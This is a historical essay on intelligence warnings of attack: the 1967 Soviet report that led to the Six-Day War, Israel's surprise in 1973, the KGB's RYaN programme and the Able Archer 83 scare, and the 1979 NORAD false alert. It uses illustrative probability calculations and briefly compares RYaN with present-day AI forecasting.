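Waiting was hard for Israel because its army consists mainly of reservists and cannot stay at full readiness for long, as the Israeli colonel Chorev explains in *Surprise Attack* (1996). American pressure delayed an Israeli attack by about a week, according to Parker. Jordan joined Egypt in a defence pact on 30 May, and Israel's leaders decided on 3 June to strike. Two days later, Israeli aircraft destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground within three hours.

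In the first days of June 1967, Nasser told his commanders to expect an Israeli strike within 48 to 72 hours. But he had also assured Jordan's King Hussein that Egypt's losses from such a strike would not exceed 15 to 20 per cent. He predicted the attack correctly but badly underestimated its effect. Striking first gave Israel a far greater advantage than he thought, so Israel's threshold for pre-emption was also much lower than he thought.

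### What Moscow and Nasser believed

Soviet officials had made similar unfounded claims in October 1966 and February 1967. The CIA analysts thought Moscow had probably invented the May report or passed it on without believing it, either to push Nasser into protecting Syria or to frighten the Syrians into restraint. They also considered whether Israel had started the rumour so that Moscow would rein Syria in.

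Parker, an American diplomat in Cairo during the crisis, went to Moscow in 1990 to ask Soviet officials about the report, and they gave a different explanation. They said the report had really been in their intelligence system, but nobody had evaluated it properly, and senior people had believed it because it fitted their view of Israel. Parker remarked that they were pleading incompetence, which he found at least as plausible as a plot. On this account, the error in 1967 came from how people judged a report, unlike the false missile alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, which had technical causes.

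The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave a secret account of the crisis to his party's Central Committee on 20 June 1967. Bar-Noi's *The Soviet Union And The Six-Day War* concludes from it that Moscow suspected an Israeli attack and wanted Egypt to deter one by moving troops to its border with Israel, thinking Israel too weak to fight on two fronts. Ginor's *How The USSR Planned To Destroy Israel in 1967* (2003) argues that the warning was disinformation, meant to provoke an Israeli strike that would justify Soviet intervention. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on the Origins of the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* points out that both historians rely on the same speech. The speech is weak evidence for either interpretation, because Brezhnev was explaining a humiliating defeat to his own party and did not disclose where the information had come from.

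The Egyptian minutes are better evidence, because officials wrote them during the crisis, when Egypt wanted promises of Soviet support. On 26 May the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told a visiting Egyptian delegation that "what you achieved is enough" and that he preferred talks to fighting. Elbahtimy also describes a Soviet diplomat pleading privately with the Egyptians not to start a war. These accounts are hard to reconcile with a Soviet plan to cause a war, but they do not show that Moscow had believed its own report two weeks earlier. Soviet officials who had lied to deter Israel would have been just as alarmed when the lie led to a blockade.

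Nasser's own statements conflict on whether Egypt already had a plan. On 22 May he told air force officers that it had had none before 13 May. Four days later he told trade unionists that he had already been authorized to carry out a plan "at the right time", and that the time came when Syria was threatened. Fawzi recalled that Nasser and Amer had been looking for an occasion to get rid of the UN force. Parker thinks they could equally have wanted a pretext or believed the report and blundered on. Karsh thinks Nasser believed it briefly, then kept going because the crisis was restoring his standing among Arab leaders, some of whom had been mocking his inaction.

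Both writers note that Nasser could have stopped in mid-May and announced that his army had saved Syria. He would have had a good chance of being believed, since Israel had made threats, Egypt had moved its army, and no attack had come.

### Did the report cause the war?

In October 1966 the Soviets also alleged that Israel was massing troops to invade Syria, but Egypt left its army where it was and signed the defence pact with Syria some weeks later. The February report in a Soviet newspaper set off no crisis either. These earlier false reports suggest that the claim alone was not enough to cause the crisis in May. By then Egypt had treaty obligations to Syria, Israel had humiliated the Syrian air force, and Eshkol had made a public threat.

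The order of events also weakens the case for blaming the report. Egypt had good evidence by 15 May that the report was false, and it expelled the UN force and closed the straits after that. Israel had said it would treat closing the straits as an act of aggression, and the closure had nothing to do with brigades on the Syrian border.

On the other hand, it is hard to see what would have sent two armoured divisions into Sinai that week without the report, and their presence there made each further step easier. Karsh argues that Arab rejection of Israel's existence had made another war "a foregone conclusion". That might explain why some war was likely, but not why it came in June 1967, and Karsh accepts that the report set off the escalation. The report was probably necessary for a war that summer. After the first two days, Nasser used it as an occasion for a confrontation that he chose to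 extend.

The warning of 13 May 1967 was not strictly self-fulfilling, because Israel did not attack Syria between 17 and 21 May, as predicted. But Israel destroyed most of Syria's air force on 5 June and sent ground troops into Syria on 9 June, 27 days after the warning. Anyone scoring the prediction "Israel will attack Syria within a month" would mark it correct, even though the Israeli brigades cited as evidence were not there.

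### The quiet spring of 1973

In the 1967 war, Israel captured Syria's Golan Heights and Egypt's Sinai up to the Suez Canal. Egypt wanted Sinai back and repeatedly massed troops along the canal. In April 1973 the signs of war multiplied, but Israeli military intelligence estimated that Egypt and Syria would not attack. In the usual account, the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on an expensive alert anyway and called up reservists, but no attack came.

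*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, which uses records of the discussions, disputes much of this. It argues that Israel's preparations concerned the medium and long term and could not have made a difference that spring. Israel also shared its analysis with the White House and the CIA and updated its war plans. It says the reservists were in uniform for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem.

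The dispute affects how much the alert cost. Calling up reservists takes people out of their jobs, and the state has to pay and supply them, so the false alarm was expensive if Israel called them up because it feared war. If they were there for a parade, the alert itself cost far less and gave Egypt less reason to back down. Either way, the officers who had taken the danger seriously lost credibility, and the head of military intelligence, Major-General Eli Zeira, gained it.

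According to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir*, Egypt and Syria had intended to attack but postponed under Soviet pressure. Israeli analysts, who did not know this, had predicted peace. When no attack came, they took it as proof that Israel's military strength was deterring its neighbours.

Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise attack, used the term "self-negating prophecy" for a warning of attack that leads the defender to mobilise, which in turn leads the attacker to delay or cancel. Even afterwards, nobody can tell whether the mobilisation was justified. In the spring of 1973, Egypt might have been holding an exercise, bluffing, backing down before an alert Israel, or postponing for its own reasons. In all four cases, an Israeli observer would have seen troops mass and no war follow. Only evidence from inside the Egyptian leadership could have shown which explanation was correct.

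Postponement is common. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* cites a study of 162 attacks with a set date, of which about 44 per cent were late, mostly because of weather or administrative problems. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an enemy has fixed an attack for a certain day, and the day passes quietly. If 44 per cent of planned attacks start late, the chance that a plan exists falls only to about 31 per cent:

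$$\frac{0.5\times 0.44}{0.5\times 0.44+0.5\times 1}\approx 0.31$$

An analyst who declares the warning false the next morning has learned too much from one quiet day.

### How repeated alarms change belief

Zeira later described how past build-ups had shaped his judgement. Egypt had massed forces in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973, each time without attacking. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* quotes his testimony that an officer who sees this happen a fourth time takes the information not as "data of war, but as data of a drill".

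This is a reasonable way to learn if the record is right. Laplace's rule, an old formula for estimating a chance from a short record, adds one to the number of attacks and two to the number of build-ups. With no record at all, it gives one half. After three build-ups and no attack it gives one fifth:

$$\frac{0+1}{3+2}=20\%$$

But if Egypt had planned to attack in the spring of 1973 and then postponed, that build-up was a real preparation for war, and counting it as one makes the estimate 40 per cent. The same three build-ups therefore support two very different forecasts, depending on how an analyst records a postponed attack.

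An attacker can also exploit the habit by holding repeated exercises. If these make the defender less suspicious, each one helps to hide the eventual attack. The attacker then partly shapes the experience the defender uses to judge new warnings. In September 1973, Israeli military intelligence classed the new signs of imminent war as false alarms too.

### The surprise of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked at about 14.00 on 6 October, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. More than 2,000 Israelis died in the war and more than 7,000 were wounded, according to the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*. The government's inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), placed most of the blame for the surprise on Zeira and his head of research.

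The commission criticised their rigid attachment to what people in Israel called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its airfields, and that Syria would not launch a full attack without Egypt. By October 1973 the belief about Egypt was out of date. Egypt had decided to rely on a dense belt of anti-aircraft missiles, which could hold off Israeli aircraft without an air force equal to Israel's, and Israeli intelligence did not know of the change, Chorev writes. Sadat, by now Egypt's president, also wanted less than a military victory, since a limited advance could break the political deadlock even if Egypt later lost the battle.

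Israeli analysts knew that their side was stronger and assumed that Egypt would not be foolish enough to attack. Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7 and the Theory of Surprise* discusses Handel's paradox that the riskier an attack looks, the less the stronger side expects it, and so the less risky it becomes.

The quiet spring may have strengthened the conception. Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft had arrived in Egypt in April, and *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* attributes the spring alarm to their arrival, which met the conception's condition about air power. If so, Israeli analysts had good reason to abandon the conception in April, even though the peaceful summer that followed seemed to support it.

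Zeira had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves in good order. Israeli plans assumed more than 48 hours. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for this promise, and found that because of it the army had no properly detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular forces alone. Israel's defence therefore depended on one forecast, from the only body that produced such estimates. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read the estimate did not know this, and the summary they received still rated war a "low probability".

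Evidence that might have distinguished an attack from an exercise was available. The commission found that Zeira had further means of collecting information but did not use them, out of "exaggerated caution". Ashraf Marwan, a well-placed Egyptian source for Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned of war on 1 October and again on the night before it began. At about 4.30 the next morning, Zeira told the army to expect an attack at 18.00. The attack came four hours earlier, so the army had nine and a half hours' warning instead of the more than two days it had counted on.

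### How much fear of escalation mattered

On 5 October the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, approved the highest alert for the regular army and the air force but did not mobilise the reserves. Elazar reinforced the front line the same day (Even, 2019, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*). In *Interlude Complacent Alert*, Harkabi writes that Israel's leaders held back because they feared total mobilisation would escalate the crisis and had an underlying belief that the Arab armies were only exercising. Chorev adds that the leaders were confident Israel could absorb an attack without excessive losses.

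These motives are hard to separate in the days before the attack, because a leader who believes the enemy is only holding an exercise will see mobilisation as both provocative and pointless. They are easier to separate on Saturday morning, when Israel's leaders had accepted that war was coming that day. Prime Minister Golda Meir quickly ordered full mobilisation, despite what the commission called "weighty political considerations". If fear of escalation had been the main obstacle, it should have made her hesitate that morning too. Israel's leaders therefore seem to have delayed mobilising mostly because they didn't believe the warning, and partly because they feared escalation.

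The decision against a first strike was different, because Israel made it after accepting the warning. With an attack only hours away, a first strike could not do much more to endanger peace, but Israel worried that the world would blame it for starting the war. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, Meir feared that a first strike like that of 1967 would lose Israel American support, as she and Dayan later acknowledged. Her concern about dependence on the United States was realistic. Doran's *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War* recounts that in the first days of the war she thought of flying to Washington incognito to beg President Nixon for help.

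The Agranat Commission's work is less useful for understanding these political fears than for understanding the intelligence failure. The commission concentrated on career officers and paid little attention to diplomacy and strategy. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War*, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, criticises this omission. An inquiry with that focus would tend to find bad intelligence estimates and might overlook a government's diplomatic reasons for restraining its army.

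### Mobilising on an uncertain warning

The commission thought Elazar should have recommended partial mobilisation at the start of the week, and extensive mobilisation by Friday morning even if Arab intentions were still unclear. In *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, Handel (1977) similarly advised mobilising when in doubt, even at very high cost. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses the 1973 war to argue that military planners should not count on a clear warning.

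Egypt's experience in 1967 shows the danger of mobilising in response to a warning. Its move into Sinai was meant to protect an ally, but it led Israel to mobilise. In 1973, Israel faced an enemy that had already decided to attack, so mobilising earlier could hardly have provoked that decision. It might have led Egypt to postpone again, and Israelis would then probably have counted a fourth false alarm. Mobilisation can provoke a war only if the enemy has not already decided to start one, and the defender does not know whether it has.

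Invented numbers show how the two risks compare. Suppose that mobilising in time saves 40 units of loss if the enemy has decided to attack. If the enemy has not decided, mobilising has a 20 per cent chance of provoking a war that costs 100, which is an expected loss of 20. With $p$ as the probability that the enemy has already decided, the two sides balance when

$$40p=20(1-p),\qquad p=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

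On these figures, an analyst who counted three false alarms would put the chance of attack at 20 per cent and advise against mobilising. One who recognised the spring of 1973 as a postponed attack would put it at 40 per cent and advise mobilising. For Egypt, by contrast, the probability that Israel was about to invade had fallen close to zero after Fawzi's visit to Syria. Staying in Sinai then had almost no defensive benefit but still risked provoking Israel.

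Handel also recommended that armies base their plans on having no warning, which would reduce the need to mobilise on a doubtful forecast. This was hard for Israel because its regular army was small, its vital areas lay close to the borders, and it could not keep its reservists under arms all year.

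## Project RYaN, the Soviet programme to forecast a nuclear attack

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders ordered their intelligence services to look worldwide for signs of a nuclear attack. They called the programme RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Some documents use VRYaN, which adds the word for "surprise". The leaders remembered June 1941, when Germany's invasion caught Soviet forces unprepared. They were guarding against the kind of mistake Israel's intelligence chiefs made in 1973, when they were too sure that no attack was coming.

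RYaN had two parts. In Moscow the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, used a computer model to compare Soviet and American power. Abroad, its officers watched for signs of a coming attack, such as troop movements and blood drives. RYaN is probably the closest Cold War equivalent of an AI forecasting system, because Soviet leaders reportedly received a computer's score of the danger as well as analysts' opinions.

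### A score for Soviet power

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the model in detail. The board, which advises the White House, read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It relied on intelligence reports for events inside the Kremlin. Censors removed many passages before the study became public in 2015.

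The KGB developed RYaN's computer model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It had told the Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the Soviet Union and the United States without such a model. The database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, economic and political factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received monthly results.

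The model set the total power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union on the same scale. KGB experts thought a score of 60 would keep the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike and that 70 would give a desirable margin. They treated 40 as the critical level. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. Another sentence in the study mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of crossing that line. Censors removed its opening, so readers cannot tell who made this claim or how much the board trusted it. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the score, and it could not say how far the model influenced the Politburo's thinking.

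The score measured relative strength. KGB analysts turned it into a forecast of attack by assuming that the United States might strike once it had decisive superiority. Better data on relative strength could not have corrected that assumption if it was wrong. The United States had been the only nuclear power until 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union, which was evidence against the assumption.

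A relative scale also meant that the score could fall when the Soviet Union had lost nothing. If Soviet power stayed the same, American growth of 12.5 per cent would take the score from 45 to the critical level:

$$\frac{45}{1.125}=40$$

The score combined economic, political and military power, so either an American economic boom or new American missiles could lower it. A Politburo member who saw only the total would not know which had caused the drop.

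The board suspected that the leaders trusted the model partly because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The leaders also had real military weaknesses to worry about. The Soviet Union kept no bombers on runway alert, and only 15 to 18 per cent of its missile submarines were normally at sea. American simulations suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their war aims.

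Some of the information that frightened the Soviets was wrong. The United States was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated that these would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. Warsaw Pact sources put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometres, but it was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases.

*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA, reports that the KGB used the program in early 1981 to produce a long-range estimate of world trends. The estimate concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. But a few months later, Soviet leaders put their intelligence services on alert for a nuclear attack.

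### The worldwide watch

The watch for indicators developed slowly. Several of the figures writers quote to show its size date from well after the crisis year of 1983.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1979 | A KGB institute starts work on methods of early warning |
| May 1981 | Soviet leaders announce RYaN at a closed KGB conference |
| November 1981 | The first requirements go to KGB stations abroad |
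| February 1983 | Moscow sends detailed instructions to stations in NATO countries |
| July 1984 | The KGB creates a RYaN division and sets aside about 300 posts, with about 50 filled |
| February 1985 | East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, orders its own systematic watch |
| 1986 | The catalogue lists 292 indicators, and the Stasi reports covering 226 |
| Late 1991 | The programme ends |

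At the KGB's 1981 conference, its head, Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982, said the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. The conference also discussed terrorism, morale and the economy, according to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's collection of translated Stasi documents with commentary. Nuclear attack was one of several kinds of surprise that the KGB was supposed to prevent.

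The February 1983 instructions gave officers seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. The officers were to find out where officials would shelter, check how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the people who would decide to use nuclear weapons. Moscow estimated that 7 to 10 days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the attack. Stations had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing, which the KGB had never required before.

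The later catalogue included unusually full car parks at the White House, officials abruptly leaving dinners, museums closing to evacuate their treasures, and the mass slaughter of cattle. Some of these signs reflected how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, would prepare for war. Fischer explains in his commentary on the documents that neither the KGB nor the Stasi had an agent who could report an American decision to launch, so they had to count signs they could observe. The two agencies do not appear to have ranked the signs or given them numerical weights, and the documents do not show how many would have amounted to a warning.

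Nate Jones, a researcher at the National Security Archive in Washington, finds the full catalogue more rational than its reputation. The watchers had, for example, identified two aircraft from which an American president could direct a nuclear war. But a sensible list can still produce constant alarms if it is long enough. Suppose that each of the 226 indicators the Stasi covered had a 2 per cent chance of appearing in any fortnight for an innocent reason. Four or five would then appear in an average fortnight of peace. If they occurred independently, a fortnight with none at all would come about once in four years:

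$$226\times 0.02\approx 4.5,\qquad 0.98^{226}\approx 0.01$$

An analyst would therefore need to know how many signs normally appear. The Stasi could watch 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77 per cent, to some degree, but that figure does not measure how well any of them predicted an attack.

### Reports that fed the demand for reports

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, called RYaN's reporting a vicious circle. Officers abroad had to send alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it". This information alarmed headquarters, which then asked for more.

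The board gives examples from his station. In March 1984 the station chief ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base. The station had found the story in a British newspaper, but it sent the report to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for more than three years. The same month, a junior officer sent an urgent message after listening to a BBC report on cruise missiles. Another report described a local campaign for blood donors, because the instructions asked for evidence of blood drives. Headquarters praised that report as especially interesting.

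KGB field reports usually left out their sources. An analyst in Moscow could therefore have read a newspaper story and then received it again as secret intelligence, without realising that both had the same origin. This is circular reporting, in which repeated information looks like independent support. Headquarters had also told officers what to look for, so their reports matched its fears partly because of its own instructions. Both errors could occur without any reaction from NATO, unlike false confirmation.

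Rewarding alarming reports also makes each one less informative. Suppose a station sends an alarming report in nine out of ten peacetime fortnights and would certainly send one before a war. An alarming report is then only about 1.1 times as likely before a war as in peacetime, so headquarters should hardly change its estimate of the risk of war when it receives one.

The London officers who handled political reporting for RYaN did not believe an attack was imminent. In 1983 two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and they suspected that the station's own alarmist reports were partly to blame. They still sent the required reports, though the station often missed its fortnightly deadline and Moscow had to send reminders. Their doubts do not seem to have reached headquarters with the reports.

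Most of these details come from one station and depend heavily on Gordievsky, who was wrong about at least one thing. He said that RYaN began to wind down in mid-1984, but the Stasi documents show it expanding then. But other intelligence officers support his account of the circular reporting. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a senior KGB officer, told the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, that the indicators needed revision and that the services had to avoid being deceived by them. Wolf wrote that the services needed to keep checking whether a development really was a crisis. Fischer reports that Yuri Shvets, a KGB officer in Washington, recalled RYaN cables going into the Politburo's daily briefing books, which would have carried the circular reporting to the top of the government.

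RYaN also had no obvious stopping point, because no number of quiet months could prove that an attack was not coming later. The monthly KGB summaries that Schaefer and colleagues published run until April 1989. One from September 1987 covers NATO's elimination of nuclear missiles under a title about indicators of a sudden nuclear attack.

### Why a NATO exercise could set off the indicators

Every autumn NATO held a command-post exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff rehearsed the decisions and messages needed to release nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November. In its scenario, Soviet forces invaded Western Europe using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes.

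NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise, in November 1983, came at a bad time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The United States had invaded Grenada in October, and the first Pershing II missiles were about to arrive. Andropov was seriously ill and had not appeared in public since August.

The instructions of February 1983 had described NATO's nuclear consultations as probably a stage in the immediate preparation of an attack. Able Archer rehearsed such consultations, used new procedures for releasing weapons and, for the first time, simulated the move from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Jones found more matches between the exercises and the later catalogue, which included large movements of American troops by air, the preparation of protective suits, and changes in communications. During the wider series of exercises that autumn,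 the United States flew 16,000 troops to Europe without using radio.

Soviet planners also had reasons to suspect exercises. The Soviet Union had used one as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968, and its training scenarios showed NATO attacking in the same way. So KGB analysts could not dismiss a warning sign just because an exercise explained it.

But signs that come from the same exercise are not independent evidence. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 0.1 per cent and believes that troop flights, protective suits and new message formats are each four times as likely before an attack. If the analyst treats the three signs as independent, they multiply the odds by 64 (4 × 4 × 4), and the chance rises to about 6 per cent. If the annual exercise produces all three signs whether or not NATO plans to attack, the chance should stay close to 0.1 per cent.

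### The case that Able Archer was dangerous

The board based its view mainly on what Soviet forces did. They began significant preparations on 20 October, well before the exercise. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would deliver them. From 4 to 10 November the Soviets suspended all flights except those collecting intelligence, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years.

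On 8 or 9 November Moscow also sent telegrams asking KGB stations in Western Europe to report on an increased state of alert at American bases, although there was no such alert. Gordievsky said the telegrams implied that the countdown to a nuclear first strike might have begun.

The board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, but found it hard to gauge how much. Some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing either to pre-empt a NATO attack or to strike back after one. The Soviets kept many of these steps secret, which was consistent with planning a surprise attack but also with trying to protect themselves without provoking their enemy. American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation. The board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

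Jones has gone further elsewhere, arguing that Soviet leaders feared the exercise could be a planned attack and were preparing for one. He is more cautious in his commentary on the Stasi papers, where he considers records of East German talks with the KGB, sent on the day the exercise began, suggestive but not conclusive.

The order of events makes it hard to blame RYaN for the military alert. Preparations began on 20 October and the suspension of flights on 4 November, so replies to the telegrams of 8 or 9 November cannot have caused either. Earlier RYaN reports may have made commanders more nervous, but the Soviet navy was already shortening the launch times of its missile submarines in 1980, the year before RYaN sent its first requirements abroad. The same fear of a surprise attack could have produced both the programme and the military precautions.

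### The case from the Warsaw Pact archives

In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles argues that Soviet leaders neither expected an attack during Able Archer nor considered striking first. He used East German, Czechoslovak and some Soviet records, and interviews with former Soviet officers. He points out that most writers who believed war had been close relied on Western documents and on Gordievsky.

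Miles's evidence indicates that RYaN was a research project in 1983. It belonged to a KGB research institute, and Warsaw Pact officials were still debating which indicators to use and whether computers could analyse them. About a month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Miles doubts that anyone would have started a nuclear war on the basis of such an unfinished system.

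This is strong evidence that no finished RYaN computer triggered the alarm, but weaker evidence against the rest of the board's account. KGB stations already had their instructions and could send alarming cables without a computer to process them. The model that scored Soviet power may also have been separate from the unfinished system for analysing indicators. If so, its scores could have been going to the Politburo since 1979, while the institute was still arguing about which indicators to watch.

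Miles also shows that Warsaw Pact officials understood the exercise. The East German military knew the outline of the scenario in advance, and reported that the nuclear stage served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. A former Soviet General Staff officer recalled that the Staff listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear-release circuits and expected to recognise a real order. Such an order would have distinguished an attack from a rehearsal, unlike troop flights or protective suits.

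The Politburo's behaviour also suggests that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack. It held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but Miles found no sign of one during Able Archer. Its next meetings, on 15 and 24 November, dealt mainly with domestic business. In July 1981 Andropov had privately told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to win without fighting. Miles adds that the General Staff had quickly accepted a duty officer's judgement that a missile warning in September 1983 was false.

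Miles accepts that some Soviet units took precautions but says they fell short of a general alert. Officers at missile bases heard that the risk was higher because of the national holiday on 7 November. He also says the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear stage, and argues that leaders who feared a disguised attack would have kept their forces ready then. This argument depends on the exact date, but the board dates the suspension of flights to 10 November and says only that the alert was evidently over by the 11th.

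His other evidence has limits too. The KGB's archives remain largely closed. Former Soviet commanders had reason to deny that they had panicked, just as Gordievsky had reason to make his information sound important. The calm in East Berlin is only indirect evidence of the mood in Moscow. Still, Miles has more evidence from the Soviet side than the board had, and it makes it unlikely that Moscow seriously planned a pre-emptive strike. The alerts are also consistent with commanders thinking an attack improbable but taking precautions anyway.

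Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, largely accepts Miles's account but asks how much it reveals about the danger of war. If the Warsaw Pact was familiar with the Able Archer exercise and understood it, its calm response was weak evidence of crisis stability. A less familiar event might have caused more trouble in the same tense year. Torigian suggests that the false missile warning in September was arguably a better test.

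Fischer has also moderated his view. In 1997 he concluded that the war scare was real, but in his commentary on the Stasi papers he admits that the stark tone of Gordievsky's material had mesmerised him, and he describes the Soviets as "nervous but not to the point of shaking in their boots".

### Perroots and the American response

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots ran intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe during Able Archer. When his side detected that Soviet air units had raised their alert, he recommended leaving American readiness unchanged. The board called this "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because officers like him had received no guidance about Soviet fears. Miles writes that Perroots feared the worst, which would make his restraint more deliberate.

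Perroots's advice not to raise the American alert level was sound whether or not Soviet commanders were frightened. The United States lost little by following it if they were calm, and if they were frightened, a higher alert would have matched the signs they were looking for and given them a reason to escalate further. Restraint would have been dangerous only if the Soviet alert had been the start of an unprovoked attack. Whether the advice prevented a war depends on how frightened the Soviets were, which is still disputed.

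The Americans also knew too little to react to everything the Soviets did. They learned the full extent of the air alert only two weeks after the exercise. In January 1989, when he was retiring as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Perroots sent a letter protesting that American intelligence had never taken the scare seriously enough. The letter led to the board's inquiry.

Miles says that the White House kept President Reagan and other senior figures out of Able Archer to show that the exercise was only a rehearsal. His source is an interview with Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, but McFarlane told the board that he could not remember hearing about the exercise. At least one of his recollections must be wrong, so the story is weak evidence that Washington took care to reassure Moscow.

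In 1984 two American intelligence estimates concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. Analysts explained Soviet talk of war as propaganda, intended partly to stop the new missiles from reaching Europe. McFarlane found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American attack, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. The board objected that the analysts had defended one explanation with too much confidence. It wanted them to estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. A 20 per cent chance that the Soviets were afraid, for instance, might deserve more attention than an 80 per cent chance that they were bluffing.

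Reagan took the possibility more seriously. A week after Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that someone ought to tell the Soviets that the United States did not intend to attack, and he later called a CIA list of unusual Soviet activity "really scary". Torigian thinks the episode may have mattered most for its effect on Reagan, whose belief in a Soviet war scare helped persuade him to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow. If Miles is right, an exaggerated account of Soviet fear made the president more conciliatory.

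### RYaN and present AI systems

A commander today could repeat the KGB's mistake by asking a language model to find signs that an adversary is preparing to attack. A large enough collection of documents will always contain some. If the software summarises a newspaper story and omits the source, the next program or analyst may count the story again. A single score can also hide the assumption that a strong adversary intends to attack, as the KGB's did.

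Software could also avoid some of the London station's errors. It can link every summary to the original article and group the reports that derive from it. It can count how often officials leave dinners early in ordinary months, which would have taken KGB officers years. These precautions would reduce double counting, but they would not reveal whether a foreign government had decided to attack.

RYaN differs from AI forecasting most clearly in speed. Its stations reported every two weeks, its model produced estimates every month, and Moscow expected at least a week between NATO's decision and the attack. That left people time to doubt the reports and to see that the attack had not come. A system that revises its estimate every few minutes would leave them much less time.

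The KGB's computers were also far more limited than present AI. There is no evidence that RYaN ever combined its indicators into a probability of attack like those displayed in Johnson's Taiwan scenario, so nobody knows how the Politburo would have responded to one. The events of 1983 also did not involve two forecasting systems reacting to each other. American commanders saw only part of the Soviet alert at the time, and on Perroots's advice they did not respond with an alert of their own.

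## False missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Officers who watch for missiles have only minutes to assess a warning, whereas KGB officers working on RYaN reported every two weeks. A missile fired from a Soviet silo would have taken about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could have arrived much sooner. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, American or Soviet computers produced false warnings of attack.

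*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report, describes how the American system worked. Satellites detected the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars then tracked the missiles. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, processed the data and sent its results to three other command posts. These were the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data straight to all four posts, so officers could compare NORAD's results with the original readings.

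### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives this explanation, correcting press reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its request failed for lack of funds.

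The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no launches. The command posts held an emergency conference and judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. Warning systems then gave only three to seven minutes' notice of a launch from a submarine off the coast, so the check could have used up all the time available.

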